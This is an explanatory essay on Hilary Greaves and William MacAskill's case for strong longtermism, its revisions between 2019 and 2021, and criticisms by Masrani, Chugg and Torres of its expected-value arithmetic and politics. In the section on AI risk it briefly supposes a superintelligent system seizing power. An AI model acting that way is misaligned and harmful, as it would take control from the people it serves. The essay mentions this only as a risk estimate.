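# Public and political criticism of Hilary Greaves's case for strong longtermism

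## What Greaves and MacAskill argued, and how the text changed

Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. Its best-known defence is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Greaves, who works on ethics and its overlap with economics, was the founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute from 2017 to 2022, and MacAskill held a research post there. The institute released a first draft in September 2019 and a rewritten version in June 2021. Oxford University Press published the paper as a book chapter in September 2025.

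Greaves and MacAskill are both prominent in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Their paper soon had opponents well outside philosophy departments. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg attacked its arithmetic, and Émile Torres attacked its politics. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in 2022 brought scrutiny to Oxford longtermism in general, and other critics have complained that the view neglects people who are suffering now. Whether these criticisms succeed depends a good deal on which version the critic had read, because Greaves and MacAskill changed their central definition between 2019 and 2021. The argument described below is from the 2021 version.

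### The claim about value

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend two theses. Axiological strong longtermism is about which options are better, and deontic strong longtermism is about what one ought to do. Most of the paper is about the axiological thesis, which covers only the most important decisions people face today. They claim that in those decisions, (i) any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and (ii) any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The near future runs from the moment of decision until a surprisingly long time later, say 100 years, and the far future is everything after that.

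They mean decisions about how a society or an individual spends money that can go to any cause, and about which career to choose. If the two clauses hold for these decisions, the thesis is true, even if they hold for no others. The thesis is also purely comparative. Greaves and MacAskill say that the good one can do after the next century is many times larger than the good one can do within it, not that the latter is small.

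To compare the two they need a common measure, and they use expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For most of the paper they also assume total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. (They think the argument survives without that assumption, of which more below.)

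Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-future benefits. Distributing them in malarial regions saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as a rough upper limit on what money can do in the near term, while granting that more speculative schemes might do better. The figure leaves out any long-run effects of the lives saved. They don't rule out that bednets might also be the best way to improve the far future, though they think that unlikely.

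So Greaves and MacAskill need to find at least one thing a society could buy whose expected far-future benefit is well above 0.025 lives per $100.

### How many people are still to come

The size of the far-future benefit depends on how many people the future holds, and here the authors offer three figures. Their main estimate of the expected number is 10²⁴, a trillion trillion. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, is what you get if humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion people in each century, and if you give no credence at all to space settlement or conscious computers. (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

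The figures differ enormously because, when possible futures vary in size by many orders of magnitude, the biggest one that we take at all seriously largely determines the expected number of people, almost regardless of what we think about the rest. Being 50% sure that nobody will live after us only halves the expected number. But if we had counted on 10 billion people per century for one million years, giving a 1% credence to a trillion per century for 100 million years would raise the expected number a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, but they have some sympathy with readers who would not want the whole case to depend on slim chances of colonising the galaxy, so they include the two smaller estimates in their calculations.

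### From asteroids to AI

Even if the future is vast, the argument fails unless something we do now makes a predictable difference to it. The effects of our actions might fade with time, so that the near future matters most. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition that the world, once in it, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If there are two such states, one much better than the other, and we can shift the odds of ending up in the better one, the effect of our action will last as long as the state does. Extinction is the obvious example, and human survival is another, since they estimate that it too can be expected to last a very long time.

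Their numbers for four ways of spending $100, in lives saved or the equivalent, are these:

| Use of the money | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid-tracking survey, already largely done | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining very large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

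The AI row concerns artificial superintelligence, systems that far exceed human abilities in nearly every domain. Such a system might seize power, or an authoritarian leader might use one to entrench his rule for good. Either would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century at 0.1% or more. They call this highly conservative, and point to a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. They estimate that $1 billion, carefully spent, would remove at least 1% of that risk. One per cent of 0.1% is one chance in 100,000, and $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so each $100 buys one chance in a trillion (10⁻¹²) of averting the catastrophe. If there would be 10²⁴ future people, each $100 saves a trillion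 lives in expectation; with 10¹⁸ people it saves a million, and with 10¹⁴, a hundred.

A hundred lives is 4,000 times the bednet figure, so the conclusion would still stand even if the guesses were much too generous. But on the restricted estimate, in the last column of the table, looking for more asteroids falls far short of bednets, and pandemic spending falls slightly short. The old asteroid survey does twice as well as bednets, but nobody can fund it again. Of the options still open, only AI does better than bednets, and it is also the one for which Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. Surveys support the 0.1% figure, but the 1% is their own judgement.

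Greaves and MacAskill also use the AI example to answer an objection about extinction. Preventing extinction is astronomically valuable only if it is bad for happy future people never to exist, and many philosophers doubt that. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover need not leave the future empty. There might be a huge population either way, perhaps mostly of conscious machines, and our efforts would change how well it fares. That seems right, but it is in tension with the restricted estimate, which excludes conscious machines. Someone who rejects machine consciousness and also holds a person-affecting view is left mainly with the authoritarian version of the worry, in which the ruler keeps a large human population.

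### Why a later life must count as much as an earlier one

One assumption that Greaves and MacAskill call near-essential is a zero rate of pure time preference, which means that well-being does not count for less merely because it comes later. They say the argument would fail with even a modest positive rate. Discounting because later people will probably be richer, or because the future may not arrive, is a separate matter.

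Their own figures show why. The restricted estimate assumes a steady 10 billion people per century. If well-being is discounted by 1% a year, everyone who lives more than 100 years from now counts for only about 3.7 billion undiscounted lives in total, however long humanity lasts. Multiplied by the one-in-a-trillion chance that $100 buys, the expected benefit in the AI example falls from 100 lives to about 0.004, roughly a seventh of what bednets achieve.

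Greaves and MacAskill regard a zero rate of pure time preference as close to a consensus among moral philosophers. They claim less agreement among economists, where 38% of the specialists in one survey agreed with it. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the moral idea behind it, that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

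### What one ought to do

None of this implies that anyone is obliged to put the far future first. Many people think that morality leaves us some freedom to favour our own lives and families, a permission philosophers call a prerogative. They also think that it forbids some acts, such as killing or fraud, however much good they would do. Philosophers call this kind of limit a side-constraint.

Greaves and MacAskill therefore argue separately for the deontic thesis. They say that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and the personal prerogatives involved are comparatively minor. They then claim that today's most important decisions meet all of these conditions. Giving to one charity instead of another, out of money already set aside for charity, breaks no side-constraint and requires little sacrifice.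 Choosing one career over another may require more, but they think it falls far short of the sacrifices that could never be morally required.

The principle is modest. It leaves room for absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, and Greaves and MacAskill deny in a footnote that their view would justify atrocities. Their argument for it relies on a wartime example. Most of us, they say, think that Britons in the Second World War had to accept separations and dangers that nobody could have demanded of them in peacetime, and the natural explanation is that so much was at stake.

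Some philosophers raise a harder objection, that tiny expected benefits to each of a vast number of people cannot add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill answer that voting, joining a protest and cutting one's carbon emissions also bring only a tiny expected benefit to any given person, yet some such acts are clearly obligatory. They concede in a footnote, though, that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people. This leaves a gap in their reply, because choosing to benefit the far future over the near future may mean passing up that chance.

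### Which text the critics quote

In the 2019 first draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill stated the thesis differently. They claimed that in "a wide class of decision situations" the best option is among a fairly small set of options with the best effects on the very long run. They concluded that when evaluating actions we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, with short-run effects serving as little more than tie-breakers.

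This sentence has harmed Greaves and MacAskill more than any other in any version of the paper. In *against longtermism* (2020), Masrani described strong longtermism as a philosophy on which one should simply ignore the consequences of one's actions over that period. His description omits the important qualifiers "in the first instance" and "often", but the draft's wording did encourage that reading.

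The 2021 text drops both the phrase "simply ignore" and the mention of tie-breakers. Its claim now covers the most important decisions instead of a "wide class" of them, and Greaves and MacAskill explicitly say that near-future benefits may be large. They still write that, where clause (i) holds, one can identify the near-best options by looking in the first instance only at far-future effects. A critic who attributes "simply ignore" to them after 2021 is therefore quoting words they withdrew, although the underlying idea remains in the paper.

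Between the 2019 draft and the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill kept the same figure for reducing AI risk but shortened their list of causes. The 2019 draft uses a single figure of 10¹⁵ future people, based on a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years at 10 billion people per century. In its AI example, they simply assume that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001%, so a gift of $10,000 does as much good as saving 100,000 lives. In the 2021 version, they reach the same 0.001% but split it into two parts that a reader can dispute separately. The worked examples in 2021 were asteroids, pandemics and AI, while the 2019 list also included climate change, speeding up progress and influencing the design of a future world government.

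The deontic argument also became more careful. In the 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill held that very high stakes tend to outweigh both constraints and prerogatives, so that one ought simply to do whatever is best. The 2021 version added the requirement that no serious side-constraint be involved, along with the footnote on atrocities. It also added full sections on cluelessness and fanaticism, two objections that the draft had barely touched.

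The 2025 chapter opens the main part of *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited and that includes critics as well as supporters. The chapter looks like a revision of the earlier paper. It still argues for both the axiological and the deontic thesis, and a reader who reviewed the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, put it among the updated versions of ideas already in print. The headline claim seems to have settled, since Greaves and Tarsney, in another chapter of the book, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote it from a 2023 text of the paper with exactly the same wording as in 2021. They add that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

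### Where the authors think the case is weakest

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill thought the most serious objection was that the effects of our actions fade with time. In the 2021 version they instead name three weak points in the case for the axiological thesis, and ask for more research on each. The first is the estimates of how much good a given sum does for the far future. The second is cluelessness, the possibility that we understand the distant effects of our actions too poorly for even expected value to guide us. The third is fanaticism, the suspicion that expected value goes wrong when it requires us to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. They reply to all three, but describe their reply on fanaticism as tentative.

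## Masrani and Chugg: the objection to the numbers

Masrani (2020) was a graduate student in machine learning when he published his post against the 2019 draft in December 2020. In *A case against strong longtermism*, the note announcing the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called himself a friend of the community who had become very worried. Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with him, followed with his own post on 26 December. Both draw on Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and then weed out the errors. They blame what they call Bayesian epistemology, the idea that a rational person attaches a credence to every claim and revises it as evidence comes in. They think this approach let Greaves and MacAskill multiply guesses together and mistake the product for knowledge.

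### The sums in the 2019 draft

In the draft, an imaginary philanthropist called Shivani wants to do as much good as she can with $10,000. Greaves and MacAskill assume that there will be 10¹⁵ future people and that, in their AI example, spending $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Her $10,000 would therefore lower it by one in ten billion, which, multiplied by 10¹⁵ people, gives an expected 100,000 lives saved.

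They also consider grants to improve the design of a future world government. They multiply a 1% chance that such a government forms within a century, a 0.1% improvement in the average life under it, and a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. The product is 10⁻⁸ for $1 billion of spending, or 10⁻¹³ for Shivani's $10,000, which comes to 100 lives. The same $10,000 spent on bednets saves about three lives, at the draft's cost of $3,500 a life.

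Masrani remarks in a footnote that Shivani could have left her money where it was if the authors had assumed "a mere ten trillion people" instead. That is easy to check:

| Use of $10,000 | Lives saved with 10¹⁵ future people | Lives saved with 10¹³ (ten trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Better world government | 100 | 1 |
| Bednets | about 3 | about 3 |

He is right about world government, which may be the only case he had in mind, but wrong about AI. The future population would have to fall to about 29 billion, or three centuries' worth of people at the draft's rate of 10 billion per century, for bednets to match AI safety. Shivani can therefore prefer AI safety without assuming an astronomically large future. But she must still believe that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which nobody has measured.

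### Measured numbers and invented ones

Masrani's best point, which he makes at length, is that the arithmetic of expected value looks the same wherever the numbers came from. Engineers in his own field estimate their probabilities from data, and they soon discover their errors if a robot keeps walking into walls. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that supplied the bednet figure, also works from careful measurement. But the figures for AI and world government are, in Masrani's words, "entirely made up numbers". He thinks the phrase "in expectation" hides this difference by turning a great deal of uncertainty into a single confident-looking figure.

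Chugg concedes that GiveWell's estimates are uncertain too and that the difference is one of degree, but he thinks we should be more sceptical of estimates that involve more guesswork. If one person thinks that AI safety work will cut existential risk by 5% and another says 10⁻¹⁹%, Chugg sees no way to decide between them. Asking experts doesn't help, he says, because they have no data either.

Some of this is unfair to the draft. Masrani writes that Greaves and MacAskill never ask whether expected value itself might be the problem. Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), rightly called this false in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*. The draft has a section on rival theories, in which Greaves and MacAskill admit to "an uncomfortable feeling of picking numbers" somewhat arbitrarily. They argued that bednets raise the same difficulty, because nobody knows the long-run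 effects of handing them out either. That is true, but it doesn't obviously help their case. If nobody knows the long-run effects of either option, the lives that bednets save in the near future are the only part of the comparison that anyone has measured.

Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, shares Masrani's worry about utopian thinking but calls his point about expected utility "off-base". He argues that if you are unsure what a probability is, you can average over the possible values, and the average will undermine longtermism only if the probabilities are much lower in the cases where the future is much larger. This is a good answer to someone who has a spread of estimates, but Masrani objects that he has no basis for any estimate.

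Owen Cotton-Barratt, who came to effective altruism from pure mathematics, pointed out in Masrani's forum thread that GiveWell's figures contain subjective judgements too. But he also said that anyone who used the Shivani calculation in earnest, rather than as a toy example in a philosophy paper, would rightly get a lot of criticism.

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill say they have "some sympathy" with the objection that their argument merely reports their own subjective probabilities, but they reply that a set of credences can be unreasonable even if it is impossible to refute. As an example, they suppose that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on bednets, and the case for strong longtermism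 would fail. They call this combination of credences unreasonable, though they grant that the issue is contentious. They also consider people who hold a range of credences instead of a single one. They doubt that any reasonable range would include the estimate of 0.001 lives, but they find this less clear.

Their example is more extreme than it needs to be. With 10¹⁴ people and the original 0.1% chance of catastrophe, bednets still do more good if $1 billion removes less than one part in 400,000 of the risk. The net reduction could be that small even for so much money, because some of the work might backfire, for instance by speeding up AI development or creating a false sense of security. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to do harm as good, and they may well be right. But the view that the two are very nearly balanced is not unreasonable,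 and no data exist to disprove it.

### Shuffling an infinite row of futures

Masrani's more ambitious claim is that the expected size of the future is undefined. He argues that the set of possible futures is infinite because somebody might shout "one!", or "two!", or any other number. If these futures were an endless row of alternating white and black balls, with the black ones representing futures where humanity has died out, half the balls would seem to be black. If the same balls were rearranged so that two black ones followed each white one, two thirds would seem to be black. Other arrangements would give four fifths or five sixths. Masrani concludes that neither the probability of drawing a black ball nor the expected number of future people has any meaning.

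The shuffling does show that we can't get probabilities by counting the balls in an infinite row and weighting them equally. But we can give them different weights. Suppose the first ball has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. If the colours alternate, starting with white, the black balls have a total probability of 1/3. Shuffling doesn't change this, because each ball keeps its weight when we move it. Mathematicians call such an assignment a probability measure. When a commenter pointed out that one can define a measure on any non-empty set, Masrani clarified that he meant we have no way of choosing the right one. That is reasonable, but it repeats the complaint about missing data, and the infinite row of balls adds nothing to that complaint.

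(A measure doesn't solve everything. If the possible populations grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected population still has no finite value. Cotton-Barratt accepted that problems of this kind remain open.)

Cotton-Barratt thought that the argument proved too little, because the technical problem would vanish if we became certain that the universe was finite in size and duration, yet Masrani would presumably dislike longtermism as much as before. He also thought that it proved too much, because if it worked, it would rule out expected values in practical situations where people use them successfully. Max Daniel, another commenter, said that the argument would stop him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party the next day.

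Elliott Thornley, who has written with Greaves and MacAskill, made the same point with a die. People might shout infinitely many things while it is in the air, but the chance of rolling a one is still 1/6. Chugg answered that with a die we care about only six outcomes. Thornley replied that a longtermist can likewise care about only two, that humanity dies out before 2100 or that it doesn't. Chugg's answer seems to concede Thornley's point, because if we can ignore the shouting when we roll a die, we can ignore similar details when we think about extinction.

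Masrani's follow-up, *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, used a stronger example, the Pasadena game. This is a gamble whose possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, form a series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the terms come to about 0.69, but reordering them can produce any total, so the gamble has no definite expected value. If you think there is even a tiny chance that you will play the Pasadena game after ordering a pizza, then ordering the pizza has no definite expected value either.

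This is a real puzzle in decision theory, but it is an odd objection to longtermism in particular, because it applies just as much to everyday choices such as what to have for dinner. Masrani avoids the puzzle by treating probabilities as tools. In his view, we assign 1/6 to each face of a die because that is useful, and we need not assign a number to everything. He says longtermists may make assumptions as well but must defend them with data or a physical theory, so he too returns to the complaint about data.

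Thornley argued that we can't decline to have credences, because someone without coherent ones will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. Another commenter objected that this shows only that our credences must be consistent if we bet on them, not that we must have any. Masrani (2021) took up that dispute separately in *re longtermism a response to the ea forum part 2*.

### Whether anything could count against it

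Chugg compares longtermists to astrologers, whose predictions are too flexible to fail. If an intervention seems less likely to work, a longtermist can make up for it by assuming more future people. He notes that if Shivani's billion-dollar programme lowered the risk by 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, AI safety would still be more than twice as effective as bednets. This understates the gap, because on the draft's figures her gift would still save 1,000 lives, about 350 times as many as bednets would. Masrani adds that the same trick works against longtermists, since anyone can invent "super x-risks" with even larger stakes and divert money from ordinary x-risks.

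This describes the arithmetic correctly, but Greaves and MacAskill don't change the population whenever they need to. In 2021 they fixed three estimates in advance, and on the smallest, two of their own examples, new asteroid searches and pandemic preparation, rank below bednets. They also say the view would be false in a world where the effects of our actions fade quickly. In the draft they allow that it was less likely to be true for a philanthropist living 100 or 1,000 years ago.

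Chugg would have done better to criticise a fallback that appears in both versions. If no known project beats bednets, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that Shivani pay for research into finding one, or put her money in a fund until one turns up. To defeat this, a critic would have to show that no such project exists or is ever likely to. Greaves and MacAskill present the difficulty of showing this as a strength of their argument, though Popper would have seen it as a weakness.

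Raising the population to offset a small probability also works only if we trust expected value when probabilities are minute. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this problem, known as fanaticism, with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die.

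They reply with an argument from the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas, which involves a chain of gambles that starts with a modest but certain benefit. Each gamble is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before, but brings a far larger benefit if it does. If every step is an improvement, the long shot at the end is better than the certain benefit at the start. To avoid that conclusion, you have to reject one of the steps and hold that no prize, however large, could make up for a very slight drop in the odds, which is also hard to believe.

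They also deny that the probabilities are so small, at least for a whole society. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They estimate that $1 billion would buy a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is ten times the risk of that drive. They admit that the case is less clear for individuals. Shivani's $10,000 would buy only a one-in-ten-billion chance, so the worry is most serious in the example that Masrani and Chugg attacked.

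### What nobody can foresee

Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history insofar as it depends on future knowledge, because we can't know today what we will only learn tomorrow. Masrani applies this to the far future. Someone in the year 1200 would not have given the invention of the internet even a low credence, because the idea could not have occurred to them.

Max Daniel checked the passage and found that Popper's claim was weaker than Masrani's argument required. Popper says his argument still allows many social predictions, including predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Daniel gave the example of climate change. Its severity by 2100 will depend on batteries and other technologies that nobody can yet describe, but he argued that this is no reason to go without a climate policy.

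In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill put the objection more sharply. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the benefits of science and might have spent their money on spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be missing something equally important. They reply that we can include a catch-all possibility in our calculations ("everything I haven't thought of"), and that a choice can be reasonable given what we know even if fuller knowledge would reverse it. Nor do they need to have thought of the best option, only one better than bednets. This is a fair defence of the person choosing, but it is less reassuring about the results, because a medieval philanthropist who included a catch-all would presumably still have paid for missionaries.

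Chugg is more worried about what longtermists would stop doing. He argues that every solution creates new problems, and that we make progress by noticing them and correcting our mistakes. Nobody writing a moral theory before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day. If people focus on the distant future, they lose the feedback they need to find their mistakes. He says that a longtermist society a century ago would have ignored measles, HIV and factory farming.

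Masrani had likewise written that longtermists would disregard the next thousand years. MichaelA replied that longtermists mostly try to influence the far future through events within that period, and so still care a great deal about that period as a means. David Manheim, commenting on that reply, thought it conceded too much. He argued that people who care about the near future only as a means can talk themselves into harming it, as economic planners did in the 20th century when they wrecked communities for growth they had wrongly predicted. Cotton-Barratt, also answering Masrani, agreed that work on problems within our foresight builds the judgement we need for harder ones. But this is advice about how to help the future, and longtermists already have a reason to keep the feedback such work provides if losing it makes the future worse.

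Chugg sides with Greaves against Masrani on whether time matters morally. Masrani argues that we should be biased towards the present because tomorrow may never come. As MichaelA pointed out, that is uncertainty about survival, not pure time preference, and Greaves and MacAskill allow for it. Their figure of 10¹⁵ people already excludes 99% of those who would live if civilisation lasted a billion years. Chugg agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that "time is morally irrelevant", and objects only that time matters a great deal for solving problems.

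### How much money would move

Chugg's objection to the arithmetic reflected a practical fear that donations to the global poor could vanish if Greaves and MacAskill proved persuasive enough, although he admitted that long-term causes did not yet dominate effective altruism. Greaves and Christian Tarsney later addressed a similar concern by distinguishing minimal from expansive longtermism. Minimal longtermism would redirect perhaps less than 2% of world output to reducing a few technological risks. On expansive longtermism, the far future would still come first even after more than half of world output had gone to it. The standard argument supports only the minimal kind because it shows that the next dollar does more good when spent on the far future, but not that the trillionth dollar would.

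The best level of spending on existential risk depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney try a simple model in which each doubling of spending brings the same extra benefit, starting from about $1 billion a year. In this model, the best level is about 0.25% of world output if the next dollar spent on existential risk now does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much.

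On the 2021 paper's most cautious AI estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as effective as bednets. With that ratio, the model implies that half of world output should go to reducing existential risk. The comparison is rough, because the model uses cash for the very poor as its benchmark, not bednets, and Greaves and Tarsney call the evidence for the model's pattern of returns far from conclusive. But it suggests that Chugg's fear was not foolish, and that the modest conclusion depends on returns falling faster than in the model or on the 2021 figures being too high.

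Greaves and Tarsney themselves describe a bleak world in which most people work on preventing catastrophes, live on rice and beans, and get little healthcare. They think it somewhat more plausible that, beyond a modest amount of specialised work, good government, education and prosperity would best protect the far future. Their main reason is that people who had to live in the bleak world would burn out or rebel.

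## Torres: the charge that the view is dangerous

Masrani and Chugg thought the calculations behind strong longtermism were worthless. Émile P. Torres worries more about what powerful people might do if they believed them. Torres, an intellectual historian, was still writing as Phil Torres when the best-known of these criticisms came out in 2021. According to the encyclopedia entry *Émile P. Torres*, Torres spent the first decade of their career as a longtermist, an effective altruist and a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to take people beyond their present biological limits).

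In July 2021 the magazine Current Affairs published Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Later that year, in the Aeon essay *Against Longtermism*, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres had defended longtermism in a book four years earlier.

Torres reasons that if the far future may hold astronomical numbers of happy people, any disaster that humanity survives will look tiny by comparison. Torres writes in Aeon that, to a longtermist, a climate catastrophe that cut the world's population by 75% for two thousand years would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two. Torres fears that this way of thinking gives rich people a respectable excuse to do little about climate change and poverty, and could give politicians a reason to sacrifice the living for people who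 don't exist yet.

Torres agrees with Greaves that we ought to care equally about people no matter when they live. But Torres rejects the idea that we also have a strong reason to make sure that vast numbers of extra people come to exist.

Since 2021 Torres has widened the attack. In a 2023 interview with the editor of Current Affairs, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, they criticised effective altruism as well. They have also argued that longtermism and related ideologies stem from eugenics, and worked with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on a broader critique of Silicon Valley's beliefs. The direct quotations from Greaves are in the 2021 Current Affairs essay, so that is the one to check.

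### Whose words they are

Most of the alarming quotations in the two 2021 essays come from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called the world wars and other great disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He also described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres also cites Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) that climate change has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, compared with one in ten for superintelligent machines.

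The charge of racism concerns a passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres says this supports white supremacy, as the scholar Frances Lee Ansley uses the term.

Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, accused Torres of selective quotation. She pointed out that right after the line about the massacre, Bostrom adds that perhaps we should regard both extinction and a recoverable collapse as "unimaginably bad outcomes". She also said that Beckstead's remark about rich countries assumes other things are equal, which they are not, since donations go further in poor countries. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reproduced Balwit's reply and answered it line by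 line, saying that the phrase "unimaginably bad" plays almost no part in Bostrom's thinking and that Beckstead's remark follows directly from his main argument.

Torres has a point about Bostrom. If you rank disasters by how much they harm the far future, calling a recoverable one unimaginably bad doesn't raise its rank. But this isn't evidence about Greaves, who with MacAskill expressly denies that the good we can do in the near future is small in absolute terms. Haydn Belfield made much the same distinction in his reply to a short book by Torres on this theme. He thought many of the criticisms of Bostrom were right, but that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill had reformulated longtermism in a way that avoided them.

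Torres does use Greaves and MacAskill's population figures to make Bostrom's point. Torres compares the 40 million civilians who died in the Second World War with 10¹⁸ future people, and likens the difference to a grain of sand next to Mount Everest. The ratio is about 25 billion to one, which is closer to a grain next to a truckload of sand. Torres also gives 10⁴⁵ as Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of how many digital beings could live in the Milky Way. That number is in the 2021 paper, but it comes from the largest of six scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill took from another researcher, and their own calculations use 10²⁴ at most.

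### Ignoring the first hundred years

Torres quotes the sentence from the 2019 draft saying that we can "simply ignore all the effects" in the first 100 or even 1,000 years and, unlike Masrani, keeps the qualifiers "in the first instance" and "often". But Greaves and MacAskill had dropped the sentence from the version released a month before Torres's essay came out. Torres had evidently seen that version, because the essay quotes it a few paragraphs later. Readers of Current Affairs would not have guessed that the two quotations came from different versions, or that Greaves and MacAskill had dropped one of them.

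Torres uses the sentence to explain why longtermists neglect climate change, which will do serious harm in the period we are supposedly free to ignore. But the same draft lists climate change among longtermist causes, and in 2021 Greaves and MacAskill rely on a duty to fight it. They do so in answering the objection that we can't owe much to future people when our choices affect which people will be born. They reply that this would undermine the case for climate policy too, since such policy also changes who is born and almost all of the expected damage falls on people who don't exist yet. Because they think governments clearly ought to take significant action on climate change, they reject the objection.

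"The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021) does not include climate change among its worked examples, and a strong longtermist with another billion dollars would probably spend it on something else. Balwit defended this ranking partly by arguing that climate change already gets billions in funding, while nuclear security has no major funder. She added that someone who declines to call a murder a genocide isn't condoning murder. This fairly answers the claim that longtermists don't care about the climate at all, but not Torres's complaint that they care too little. That complaint still stands for anyone who, like Torres, thinks climate change should be among the world's top priorities.

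### Two buttons

In the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill write that even if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, making early extinction less likely by "one millionth of one percentage point" does as much good as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will come into existence. Torres says Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin, because the two options are equally good on their view.

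The arithmetic is right. One percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million. Multiplied by 10¹⁴ people, this gives 10⁶, a million lives. But 10¹⁴ is the lowest of the authors' three estimates, and Torres replaced the words that identify it as such with an ellipsis. On the other two estimates, the buttons are not equal:

| Expected future people | Value of the extinction button, in lives saved | Compared with the rescue button |
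|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 1 million | equal |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 10 billion | 10,000 times as good |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) | 10 billion times as good |

So the cut made the example milder, if anything. On their main estimate, Greaves and MacAskill would not need a coin.

Nearly all of this value comes from people who don't exist yet. About eight billion people are alive today, and one chance in 100 million of saving all of them amounts to about 80 lives. To get from 80 to a million, you have to count creating a happy person as just as good as saving one. Total utilitarians do, but Greaves and MacAskill adopt total utilitarianism only "temporarily" and call it controversial. When Balwit pointed this out, Torres replied, "They provide the case for longtermism; I am criticizing that case."

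Torres also argued against the theory itself. In Torres's example, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off in 1,000 years and kill a million people. Suzy creates a technology that, in 1,000 years, will prevent a million people from being born. If the same amount of well-being is lost either way, a total utilitarian must regard the two acts as equally bad, and anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should be willing to torture Suzy. Torres finds that monstrous, and most people would probably agree. But the objection is to total utilitarianism as a guide to action, and Greaves and MacAskill don't use total utilitarianism that way. In their argument about what we ought to do, they allow that torture may be wrong however much is at stake.

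That argument also matters for the buttons, because two options can be equally good without both being permissible. You might think, for instance, that you owe it to the million living people to save them. Under Greaves and MacAskill's principle, when the stakes are this high, you should choose an option close to the best unless a serious side-constraint forbids it. If the buttons tie, both are close to the best, so you may save the million but don't have to. On the main estimate, the rescue button is far from the best, and failing to save people, unlike killing them, is not usually thought to break a side-constraint. The principle therefore seems to require you to let a million people die for a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, which is a good deal worse than flipping a coin to choose between the buttons.

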